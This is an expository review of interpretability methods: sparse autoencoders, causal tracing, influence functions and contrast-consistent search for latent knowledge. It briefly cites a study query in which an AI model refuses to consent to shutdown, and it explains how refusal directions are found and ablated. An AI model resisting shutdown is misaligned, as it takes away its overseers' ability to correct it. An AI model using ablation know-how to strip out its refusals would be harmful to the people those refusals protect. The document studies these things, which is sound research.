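# Unsupervised Discovery of Behaviours in Neural Networks Compared with Supervised Attribution

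## Finding a behaviour by name and finding one without a name

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which an automatic training process sets. People design that process but rarely understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability research tries to work out those mechanisms after training.

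In supervised attribution, researchers start with a behaviour that someone has already named, such as declining a request or recalling a fact, and look for the internal parts of the network, or the training examples, that produce it. In unsupervised discovery, they first break the network into components without using behavioural labels, then work out what each component does. Sharkey and colleagues draw the same contrast for internal parts, between methods that look for the roles of components and methods that look for components that fill given roles. Researchers can't use supervised attribution to investigate a behaviour they haven't thought of, and unsupervised discovery may produce components that don't help answer any useful question.

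### One prompt, from input to gradient

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) explains its method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a language model should continue with "Seattle". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Needle" may become "Need" and "le"), and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small feed-forward network (an MLP) processes each token's vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector it received. The vector for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

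A model computes new activations for each prompt using the same parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine what each layer does. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for a language model is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Seattle", a model that gave it a probability of 0.923 has a loss of about 0.08, and one that gave it 0.001 has a loss of about 6.9. The gradient of the loss has one entry per trainable parameter and points in the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the loss fastest, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

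"Direction" has its geometric meaning throughout. An activation with 2,000 entries is a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space along which one can measure or shift the activation. Moving along a direction in weight space changes many parameters together, in fixed proportions.

### Behaviours and queries

A behaviour is a regular pattern in a model's outputs, such as recalling facts about landmarks, writing bulleted lists, or declining certain requests. This definition is too loose for a calculation, so attribution needs a query, which is a precise statement of what the researcher wants explained.

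A query can be a single prompt with its output. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use one in which a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down and the assistant declines. A query can also be a measured quantity. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) takes the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and subtracts the logit of a wrong answer, "Milan", from that of the right one, "Virginia". Or a query can be a set of labelled examples. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collect at least 32 prompts that a model should refuse and as many harmless ones, average the activations over each set at a fixed token, and subtract one average from the other to get a refusal direction. Researchers also use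 labelled examples to train probes, simple classifiers that predict from an activation whether a concept is present.

Each of these is narrower than the behaviour it stands for. Whatever an attribution method returns, it returns for the query.

Refusal, one of two behaviours that recur throughout the subject, shows how much this can matter. In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues define a refusal as a response in which the model partly or completely declines to comply with an instruction. They separate cases where the model should not comply, such as when the request is illegal or invades someone's privacy, from cases where it cannot. The second group includes requests with missing context, as when a user asks for help with an error in a program but forgets to include the program. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), a research institute's summary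 of the work behind *The Art of Saying No*, also treats underspecified requests separately from unsafe ones. For underspecified requests, it recommends a clarifying question or an answer that covers several possibilities. Below, "safety refusal" means declining a request as harmful, as distinct from "asking for missing input".

Safety refusal and the response to incomplete requests also differ inside a model. Joad and colleagues compared their directions in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was only 0.127. It rose to 0.550 when the safety prompts came from the same dataset as the incomplete requests, so part of the gap probably comes from the datasets. The distinction matters when interpreting *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), which reports two components for "refusal" whose characteristic response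 is to ask the user to provide the input. These components are evidence about how a model asks for missing input, but provide little evidence about how it turns down a request for help with a crime.

Factual recall, the Space Needle case, is the other running example. It is much easier to state as a query because there is usually one right answer and its probability is easy to measure.

### Attribution to internal parts and to training examples

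*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats both forms of supervised attribution as ways to score a list of candidates for a given model output f(x) on an input x. The two forms differ only in the candidates they score. Component attribution assigns a score γ_k(x) to each internal part c_k, and data attribution assigns a score ψ_j(x) to each training example x^(j).

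For internal parts, causal tracing is a clear example. Meng and colleagues run the model three times:

1. On the clean prompt, storing all the activations.
2. On the same prompt with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer.
3. With the noise again, but with one stored clean activation put back at a chosen token and layer.

The score of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. In a similar example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the noise cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.923 to 0.001. Meng and colleagues tested over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token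 of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

This is good evidence that the activation carries information about the fact at that point, but weaker evidence about where the model stores the fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied two newer models with about 8 billion parameters each. They found that for most facts, several layers, often not adjacent, had to process the subject, and that at least one alternative set of layers could do the same job.

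The most direct way to attribute a behaviour to training examples is to delete one document, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Testing N documents this way takes N further training runs. Influence functions estimate the change without retraining, and Grosse and colleagues applied them to models of up to 52 billion parameters. Each new behaviour still requires a pass over the candidate documents, so Q behaviours and N documents require on the order of Q × N comparisons.

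Rosser calls such methods "supervised" because the user has to specify a behaviour before the scoring starts. This is broader than the usual meaning, which is training on labelled examples. A causal trace of one fact involves no training, but it counts as supervised here because someone chose the fact.

### The sparse dictionary

Most unsupervised methods share one simple model. They take a large collection of vectors and look for a dictionary of directions d_1, d_2, …, d_K such that each vector x is close to a sum of only a few of them:

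x ≈ Σ_j a_j d_j, with most of the coefficients a_j equal to zero.

The same dictionary is used for every x, but each x has its own coefficients. The method finds the dictionary and coefficients by minimising the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on either the number of non-zero coefficients (L0) or the sum of their absolute values (L1).

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty adds. Let the dictionary hold d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (0.6, 0.8), and let x = (3, 4). Then x equals both 3d_1 + 4d_2 and 5d_3, so the reconstruction error is zero for both descriptions. Either penalty is lower for 5d_3, which uses one coefficient instead of two and has a total size of 5 instead of 7.

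The example deliberately uses three directions in a two-dimensional space. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, however, networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions because only a few concepts are active at a time. If this is right, a useful dictionary needs more directions than the space has dimensions, and its coefficients must be sparse. That the network uses the sparsest description is still an assumption, and Sharkey and colleagues list reasons to doubt it.

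Methods can also decompose vectors other than activations. Rosser decomposes the gradients of individual training documents and calls the resulting directions gradient atoms. A related family of methods, including the one in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), splits the weights into pieces that add up to the original weights.

### The sparse autoencoder

For activations the standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained on the activations of a larger one whose weights stay frozen. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, it has an encoder and a decoder:

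f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ, in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output f(x) holds the coefficients, one per feature. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec, which are the dictionary directions, plus a constant. Training minimises

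L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁,

where λ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity.

The L1 penalty makes every active coefficient too small, a bias that *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes as shrinkage. Suppose an activation is exactly c times one dictionary direction of unit length. The best coefficient a minimises (c − a)² + λa, which gives a = c − λ/2 when c is larger than λ/2. Two common variants avoid this bias. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest coefficients for each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, sets anything below it to zero, leaves anything above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features. He and colleagues use JumpReLU SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, they train dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 features, with a target average of 80 or 160 active features per token.

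The reconstruction is never perfect, and the part it leaves out can matter a lot. Sharkey and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features for GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

### Decompose, rank, name, test

A decomposition is a list of unnamed vectors. Getting from these to a statement about behaviour involves ranking the vectors, describing them and validating the descriptions. Sharkey and colleagues describe a cycle of decomposing, describing and validating. It helps to add ranking as a separate stage because a dictionary may hold tens of thousands of components, and people look closely at very few.

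Some ranking scores use no information about behaviour. Rosser, for instance, ranks each atom by how closely the gradients of its top documents agree. Other scores use labels. Joad and colleagues measure how much more often each SAE feature is active on prompts the model should decline than on harmless prompts, and keep the features with the largest difference.

Naming a feature usually relies on examples. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions two methods, finding the inputs that activate a feature most and intervening on its direction to see what changes. Since nobody can read through thousands of features, a language model often does the naming. In the basic method, described by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a language model is shown texts with high and low values of a feature and asked what the high ones share. A language model then marks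 other texts for that concept, and the explanation is scored by how well those marks agree with the real feature values. A good score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not whether the feature affects the output.

That calls for an intervention. Ablation removes a component, or replaces it with a neutral value. For a direction r of unit length, Joad and colleagues compute

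x′ = x − (x · r) r,

which subtracts exactly the part of the activation that lies along r. To ablate SAE features they encode the activation, set the chosen coefficients to zero and decode. (The decoded activation also contains the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error, so the fair comparison is with an unablated reconstruction.) Steering adds a direction instead:

x′ = x + αr,

with α setting the strength. Steering also works in weight space, where one adds a multiple of a direction to the parameters.

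If ablating a component weakens the behaviour, the model was relying on that component, at least on those prompts. If ablation has no effect, the component may be irrelevant, or another part of the model may have compensated for its loss. Joad and colleagues suspect compensation in Llama 3.1 8B, where ablating the safety direction worked poorly. Steering shows that pushing activations along a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally produces it that way. A strong enough push can also move activations outside their range in training, so steering along random directions at the same strength is a useful control.

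### Where supervision gets back in

Strictly, only the fitting of the dictionary is unsupervised. People make many decisions before and after that step, and some of those decisions bring in the labels that the method was meant to avoid.

The choice of training text is easy to overlook, but it can affect what an SAE's dictionary can express, even when nobody labels anything. The interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* found that SAEs trained on web text could not rebuild the refusal direction of a small Qwen chat model from a few interpretable features.

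| Point of entry | What people decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which texts supply the vectors, and so which behaviours can appear at all | Training on chat data gave SAEs that captured the refusal direction better (*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*) |
| Sparsity setting | How many components may describe one vector, and so how broad each component is | With 5,000 documents, a penalty of 0.01 gave atoms that typically covered about 2,500 documents each; 0.1 gave about 100; 1.0 gave none (Rosser) |
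| Ranking | Which components anyone looks at, with or without behavioural labels | A hacking request and a written refusal served to pick out candidate refusal features (He and colleagues) |
| Naming | Which examples the namer sees, and which words it uses | A language model compares texts with high and low feature values (Peng and colleagues) |
| Testing | Which prompts to run, and what counts as the behaviour | A response counts as a refusal if it contains a listed phrase such as "I'm sorry" (He and colleagues); 100 questions per atom, scored by a text-pattern detector (Rosser) |

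The features an SAE finds also depend partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

Labels weaken a claim of discovery more at some stages than at others. Labels used in the final test do not weaken it if the component and its name are already fixed, since any test of a hypothesis about refusal needs some way to recognise a refusal. Labels used in the ranking are more serious. When He and colleagues use a written refusal to find refusal features, they are running a supervised search through an unsupervised dictionary. Success shows that the dictionary contains something useful for a behaviour they had already named, but not whether anyone reading it without that example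 would have noticed refusal. Peng and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they ask whether a concept is an input to the task or an output of it. The same SAE can serve either purpose, so readers of any study need to check when somebody first named the behaviour.

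## What theory and synthetic tests say about recovery without labels

When nobody names a behaviour in advance, the main evidence that a component is real is that it helps describe the network's activations, weights or gradients. Many sets of components can do that equally well, so unsupervised discovery needs further assumptions to choose between them. Theorists have worked out conditions under which a method chooses the right set, and researchers can test this directly by planting known features in artificial data and checking which ones the method finds.

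### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose a dictionary reconstructs an activation exactly, so that x = Da, where the columns of D are the directions and a holds the coefficients. For any invertible matrix R,

x = D a = (D R)(R⁻¹ a).

Replacing D with DR and a with R⁻¹a changes the directions and the coefficients but not the reconstruction. More data doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the same R works for every activation.

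For a numerical case, let the true directions be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1), and let R be the rotation with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The rotated directions are then e₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and e₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), and both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly:

| Activation | Coefficients on d₁ and d₂ | Coefficients on e₁ and e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 4 and −3 |
| (0, 5) | 0 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
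| (4, 3) | 4 and 3 | 5 and 0 |

Sparsity can distinguish the true dictionary from the rotated one. If only one true feature is active at a time, the true dictionary needs one nonzero coefficient per activation and the rotated one needs two. Both the L0 and the L1 penalty favour the true dictionary in this case.

In the bottom row, the two features nearly always occur together in a ratio of 4 to 3, so the rotated dictionary is sparser and a method that looks for sparsity will return e₁, a blend of the two. This is a mistake if later layers use d₁ and d₂ separately, but the activations alone don't show whether they do.

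Reordering the directions, or flipping the signs of both a direction and its coefficient, is harmless because it leaves the number of active coefficients unchanged. In this literature, "recovery" therefore means finding the directions up to order and sign, and sometimes scale.

### When the sparse answer is unique

When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, an activation may have several sparse descriptions, even if the correct dictionary is known. The standard condition that rules this out uses the dictionary's *spark*, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If at most k features are active at once and the spark is greater than 2k, the sparse description is unique. To prove this, suppose two descriptions a and a′, each with at most k active features, give the same activation, so that D(a − a′) = 0, where D is the dictionary. The difference a − a′ has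 at most 2k non-zero entries, and any 2k directions are linearly independent, so the difference must be zero.

In n dimensions, any n + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the condition can only hold if k is at most n/2. Randomly chosen directions meet it up to that limit. For example, with thousands of random directions in a 100-dimensional space, every combination of up to 50 of them still has a unique sparse description.

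This assumes exact reconstruction, which SAEs never achieve. Two directions one degree apart are linearly independent, but a small error is enough to confuse them. A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z with at most k active features. With a small δ, any few directions are nearly perpendicular, and small errors in the activation cause only small errors in the coefficients. Checking this for a dictionary of 4,096 features with 40 active would mean examining more than 10⁹⁶ combinations.

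Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, get round this by requiring the property only for combinations that occur in the data. They prove that two SAEs trained independently will have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same coefficients if four conditions hold:

- Both SAEs have a low reconstruction error.
- The features that are active in any two inputs, pooled together, satisfy the restricted isometry property.
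- Features occur in varied enough combinations. For every feature, some pairs of inputs share that feature and no other, and no two features always occur together.
- For each combination that occurs, the coefficients vary freely over some range.

The third condition fails in the bottom row of the numerical example. It also seems the least likely to hold for language, where many concepts rarely appear separately.

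Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as agreement between training runs because agreement can be measured on real models, for which nobody has a list of the true features. Agreement is a weaker property than correctness, since two runs on data like the bottom row could agree perfectly on e₁. Disagreement is more informative because two conflicting dictionaries can't both be the network's true set of features.

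They also prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, given any encoder, there is another that reconstructs equally well but activates different features on some inputs. Two SAEs could therefore share a direction but activate it on different texts, which could lead researchers to name it differently.

The experiments measure both kinds of agreement. The synthetic data have 768 dimensions and 4,096 planted features, with 40 active at a time. The real data are activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. In the table, dictionary similarity is the average cosine similarity between matched features from two runs, and overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

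| SAE design | Synthetic: dictionary similarity | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: dictionary similarity | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK (allows negative coefficients) | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE (adds a penalty for directions that interfere) | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME (adds a five-step encoder) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

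TopK does badly on the synthetic data because the planted features take negative coefficients as often as positive ones. A TopK SAE normally produces only positive coefficients, so it would need 8,192 directions and has only 4,096. AbsTopK fixes that, but its overlap is still only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues discarded the encoder and used a slower greedy algorithm to find coefficients from the same dictionaries, the overlap rose to 0.914, so the dictionaries were mostly stable and the low overlap came mainly from the simple encoder.

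The most elaborate of the four designs is nearly perfect on synthetic data with planted features but the least stable on Pythia, even though it reconstructs Pythia's activations best. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the difficulty of optimising the design.

### Other guarantees, and what they assume

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions and their number is unknown. The proof assumes that each data point contains at most a fixed number of features and that there are at least as many data points as features. When the number of features is unknown, the identified set is the smallest one that accounts for the data, which may not be the set the network uses.

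*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It proves full recovery by an SAE only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every activation contains a single feature. When more than one feature is active, some can shrink or disappear in the SAE's output. Typical SAEs for language models have dozens of active features per token, far from that limit.

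Both results assume that the network represents its features as directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when that should be true. They consider a network trained to classify inputs whose labels depend on n′ independent linear combinations of hidden factors. They prove that if the representation has at least n′ dimensions, the best possible network represents the relevant factors linearly, though usually mixed together. With fewer dimensions, the best representation is generally nonlinear. They checked this with n′ = 8 and representations of 2 to 10 dimensions. Below 8 dimensions, nonlinear encoders fitted the labels better than linear ones, and from 8 upwards both fitted them almost perfectly.

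Separating the mixed factors requires extra assumptions. Sparse dictionary learning can separate them if the factors are sparse and the spark exceeds 2k. Alternatively, if the network has exactly as many neurons as factors, neuron outputs can't be negative, and training favours small activations, each neuron ends up with one factor. The numerical example illustrates why non-negativity helps, since the rotated dictionary needs a coefficient of −3.

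Zhou and Klindt's results describe networks that have reached the lowest possible loss, which large models don't reach. For a language model, n′ is also unknown, so nobody can say which side of the threshold it falls on. These theorems make recovery without labels a reasonable hope, but most of them depend on conditions that researchers can't verify in a real model without already knowing the true features they are trying to find.

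### The impossibility of disentanglement without assumptions

A representation is *disentangled* if changing one underlying factor, such as the colour of an object in an image, changes only one of its coordinates. Around 2017 and 2018, several methods promised to learn such representations from unlabelled images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that no method can do this without assumptions about the data.

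For example, two independent factors that each follow a standard normal distribution form a round cloud of points when plotted against each other. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves its distribution unchanged, but each new coordinate is an equal mixture of the old ones. The data alone therefore give no reason to prefer one pair of coordinates to the other. Locatello and colleagues show more generally that, for any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations preserve the distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. A representation that is disentangled with respect to the original factors is entangled with respect to the transformed ones, and both sets of factors generate the same images with the same probabilities.

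Locatello and colleagues are explicit that unsupervised discovery may still work despite this result. Real data may have structure that a method can exploit through its inductive biases, the assumptions that make it prefer some solutions to others. SAEs make two strong assumptions, that activations are linear sums of features and that few features are active at once. Linearity alone rules out most of the transformations in the impossibility proof. A 1994 theorem guarantees that independent factors can be recovered from linear mixtures if the factors don't follow a normal distribution. The impossibility result therefore applies to an SAE only to the extent that the SAE's assumptions are false, for instance if the network stores some features along curves.

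The experiments are in some ways more worrying than the theorem, because labels were still needed to pick out a good model even though training hadn't used any. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of regularisation and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets, and scored them with the true factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the random seed. None of the scores that could be computed without labels, such as reconstruction error, reliably distinguished good runs from bad ones. Settings that had worked on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time, even with the same measure of success.

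One response was to add a little supervision. Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, analyse three kinds: labels for some of the factors, pairs of examples that share a factor, and pairs ranked by how much of a factor they have. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) needs even less. It proves that pairs of observations that share some factors can be enough, even if nobody identifies which factors they share. The set of shared factors must vary between pairs so that, for each factor, two such sets sometimes have only that factor in common. Nelson and colleagues put almost the same requirement on the features of an SAE. In both cases, two factors can be separated because they sometimes occur apart. Locatello co-wrote both the Nelson paper and the impossibility result.

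### Searching for truth without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a single concept that researchers have named, truth, whereas the methods so far try to recover everything. It replaces labelled examples with a description of how truth behaves. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to find out what a model knows even when its output is false or people can't supply the right answers.

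CCS starts from yes-or-no questions. Each question q becomes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The model processes both texts, and Burns and colleagues record an activation from each. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" texts and the average "No" activation from all the "No" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect which word came last. A linear probe then turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average over all questions of

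[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The left-hand term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the right-hand term, the confidence loss, is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, against 0.25 for two outputs of 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever gave the higher accuracy in their evaluation.

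Early results for CCS were promising. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, it answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (with a correction for their bias towards particular answers) and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. A prompt full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

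Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would have the consistency properties of truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question has them. Take any function h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains the letter z. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency loss is

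[h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0,

and the confidence loss is zero because one of h(q) and 1 − h(q) is always zero. The probe has the lowest possible loss and classifies questions by the letter z.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues prove a second theorem for a symmetrical version of the loss. Replacing a probe's output p with 1 − p for both texts in a question's pair changes the answer to that question but not the loss. One can therefore start with any probe and produce any classification with the same loss by choosing which answers to change.

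Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist as functions. A linear probe may be unable to express most of them, and training may never reach them. CCS could still find truth in practice if truth were the most prominent feature that a linear probe can express. Most of the paper consists of experiments on whether this happens.

One experiment added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. With the Chinchilla 70B model, the accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the CCS probes had instead learned to separate "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Runs that differed only in their random starting values split into two groups, one that found the inserted word and one that didn't.

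Because texts in real datasets don't end in "Banana", other tests used more natural distractions. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice about each review, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion of the text in question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then predicted her answer about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct one. With a version of T5, a Google language model, that had been tuned to follow instructions, Alice's opinion had to be repeated several times before the methods predicted it.

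The probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a feature for whether two words in the prompt match would explain the explicit-opinion result equally well. Even then, CCS would have found a feature other than truth.

Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the same activations, worked well throughout. On one topic-classification task with T5, the probe succeeded while no unsupervised method did better than guessing. The information was in the activations, but it wasn't prominent enough for the unsupervised methods to find.

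Later work mostly supports the criticism. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) makes the same point about binary variables and reports that CCS didn't reliably reach good solutions across nine datasets, with 30 random starts on each. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix CCS by clustering activations before normalising them. This removes some distracting features, but leaves open whether the next most prominent feature will be the desired one.

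The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. It reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS. On a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0% and 67.0%. But better accuracy on standard tests doesn't settle the problem if truth happens to be the most prominent feature in those tests.

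Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built several test datasets for *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, including one of political statements that can be sorted by factual accuracy or by political leaning. Most methods did well when the prompt asked about leaning and badly when it asked about accuracy, because leaning was more prominent in the model. The methods included CCS and a relative of the label search that needs less compute. A probe trained on labels from an easier task, comparing numbers, also failed to perform reliably across the new datasets, so labels help only if they come from data close enough to the target. Combining several predictors, or mixing labelled and unlabelled training, recovered part of the lost performance.

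### Planting 3,200 features

CCS tends to return whatever is prominent. Similarly, an SAE tends to return the features that most reduce reconstruction error, and experiments with planted features show how much it can miss.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions. Each activation is a sum of about 20 of these directions, with positive coefficients of similar size. They trained TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on this data. BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch instead of for each activation, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. The researchers gave every SAE exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, although neither number is known for a real model.

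They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when it is no better than always predicting the average activation. For recovery, they compared each planted direction with the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary. A cosine similarity above 0.8 is a fairly generous standard, since it allows the two directions to be up to 37 degrees apart.

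In one version of the test, where all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although all three had an explained variance of about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each activation leaves less room for alternative solutions.

In the more realistic version, the most common features were active about once in 16 activations and the rarest about once in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, although Matryoshka found a few more of middling frequency and missed some common ones.

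Much of this happens because rare features contribute little to the variance. When features have similar strengths, each contributes roughly in proportion to how often it is active. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of the variance, and the rarest half for less than 1%. An SAE could ignore that rarest half, 1,600 features, and do almost as well on the measure it was trained on. Even the rarest of these features would be active about 1,600 times in a training run of 500 million tokens, the amount Korznikov and colleagues used for real models, so a shortage of examples isn't the main obstacle.

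The uniqueness condition doesn't explain the failure either. With random directions in 100 dimensions, a sparse description is unique for up to 50 active features, and here about 20 are active. A perfect solution existed, but three of the four designs did not find it.

### How close the artificial data come to a real model

These data are easier to decompose than real activations because every activation is a sparse sum of directions, the features are independent, and the SAE has as many latents as there are features. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would therefore be harder.

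That isn't quite right, because the features in the planted test are also unusually crowded. Nelson and colleagues measure crowding in a set of features twice as large as the number usually active. They add up each feature's squared cosine similarities with the others, then average these sums over the set. For random directions in n dimensions with k active, the result is about (2k − 1)/n. In this test that is 39/100, or 0.39. For random directions in Gemma 2 2B, a real model that Korznikov and colleagues also study, it would be about 0.14, given 2,304 dimensions and 160 active features. The dictionaries that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia scored between 0.11 and 0.18. As far as interference is concerned, separating features may therefore be easier in a real model than in the planted test. Crowding can't be the full explanation, though, because TopK handled it when the features were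 equally common.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark in which features are correlated and some are special cases of others. Its standard version has 16,384 planted features with very unequal frequencies (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026). Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on it with 20 active features. The average similarity between a planted feature and its closest match was 0.644 for TopK and between 0.309 and 0.441 for the others, while explained variance ranged from 0.77 to 0.90. Allowing 100 active features raised TopK's similarity to 0.825, but none of the others reached 0.5. Independent features and having only 100 dimensions therefore do not fully explain the gap between reconstruction and recovery.

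Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that SAEs with a more powerful encoder could improve their reconstructions by exploiting interference between features, without learning the planted features. This fits Nelson and colleagues' results on Pythia, where a five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the least stable features.

Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's advantage an artefact of the simplified setting, because on real activations TopK SAEs did little better than versions with randomly fixed parts. So the synthetic tests don't establish which SAE to use on a language model, and the 7 to 9% figure isn't an estimate of the share of features SAEs find in real models. The tests do show that an SAE can reach an explained variance of 0.7 while missing more than nine-tenths of the features, even when the assumptions behind SAEs are exactly true.

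### What this means for rare behaviours

If real SAEs also favour common features, they will tend to miss behaviours too rare for anyone to have noticed, which are the ones people most want unsupervised discovery to find. But a feature's contribution to the variance also grows with the square of its coefficient, so a feature that is ten times as strong can be a hundred times as rare and contribute as much. The planted features all had similar strengths, so the test can't show how often greater strength lets an SAE recover a rare feature. A behaviour that is rare across documents may also affect many tokens in each document where it occurs.

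Rarity is also a problem for searches like CCS. CCS assumes roughly equal numbers of true and false statements, but a search for malicious code will involve mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues tested this with computer commands, using training sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. No method they tried was reliable across the imbalanced datasets and their other two challenges.

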